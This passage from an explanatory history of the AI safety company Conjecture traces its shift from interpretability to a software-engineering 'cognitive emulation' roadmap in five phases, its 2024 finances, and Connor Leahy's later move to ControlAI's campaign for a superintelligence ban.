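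This is a demanding goal because errors compound. If each step independently succeeds 95 percent of the time, all ten succeed only about 60 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, all ten succeed about 90 percent of the time. Leahy wrote that the building blocks worked with "perfect accuracy", but gave no test results. The system still contained language models that nobody could interpret. The original plan had been to replace as much of the black box as possible. The new plan was to give each model a small job and check the result.

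Leahy thought businesses and safety researchers both wanted software that does exactly what it is told, and he reported that the company was already working with its first enterprise customers. He also said it had built state-of-the-art language models, but didn't name any. His remark doesn't show that the founders broke their promise not to build models beyond the state of the art. *Cognitive Emulation*, an undated Conjecture product page, advertises workflows that customers can read and edit, unlike large language models, which it describes as uninterpretable.

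The December 2024 roadmap moved further towards software engineering. Leahy and Alfour compared AI development to working on an old database program whose code nobody fully understands. Each time programmers change a line, they have to run millions of tests to see what has broken. A neural network is worse, because nobody can test its parts separately. Leahy and Alfour proposed a plan with five phases, some of which overlapped.

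| Phase | Aim | State in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure | Make AI programs easy to write and run | Tactics, a platform open to the public |
| 2. Programming language | Build language models into the language itself | CTAC, an early proof of concept |
| 3. Horizontal scaling | Combine many simple programs without losing track of them | Some debugging tools, for internal use |
| 4. Vertical scaling | Teach a model chosen facts and check what it infers from them | Research on fine-tuning |
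| 5. Cognitive emulation | Write programs that solve problems as people do | Some research; mostly a long-term goal |

The third phase was inspired by Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 plays the video game Minecraft by writing small programs and reusing them later. People can read these programs, so the system gains abilities without its neural network becoming harder to understand. But the collection soon gets untidy. Voyager began with sensible programs for crafting a chest or mining coal, then added separate ones for catching exactly five fish and mining exactly five pieces of coal. Conjecture wanted to prevent this with good software design and human review.

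For the fourth phase, Leahy and Alfour imagined an "empty" language model that learns patterns of reasoning but no facts, so that developers could add facts one at a time and observe the effects. The company could not afford to train one. Cognitive emulation had been the company's whole strategy ten months earlier. It was now the last and most speculative phase, although Leahy and Alfour said they had already done a fair amount of work on it.

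A little of the first agenda survived in the internal debugging tools, some of which examined a network's attention patterns to work out why a prompt had failed. This is interpretability on a small scale, and it gives developers something concrete to do differently, which the founders had found missing from the polytope paper.

### 2025 and 2026

The newest posts listed on Conjecture's website are two December 2024 tutorials on building simple games and web apps with Tactics. At the rate its cash fell in 2024, the £2.9 million left at the end of the year would have lasted about seven months, so the company needed new revenue or investment in 2025 to continue at the same size. It is unclear how much research it has done since.

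Leahy stopped being chief executive in 2026, according to Wikipedia, and now works for ControlAI. On its main campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, ControlAI asks the public to support a ban on developing superintelligent AI. Conjecture's leaders had recommended the same thing to their critics in June 2023.
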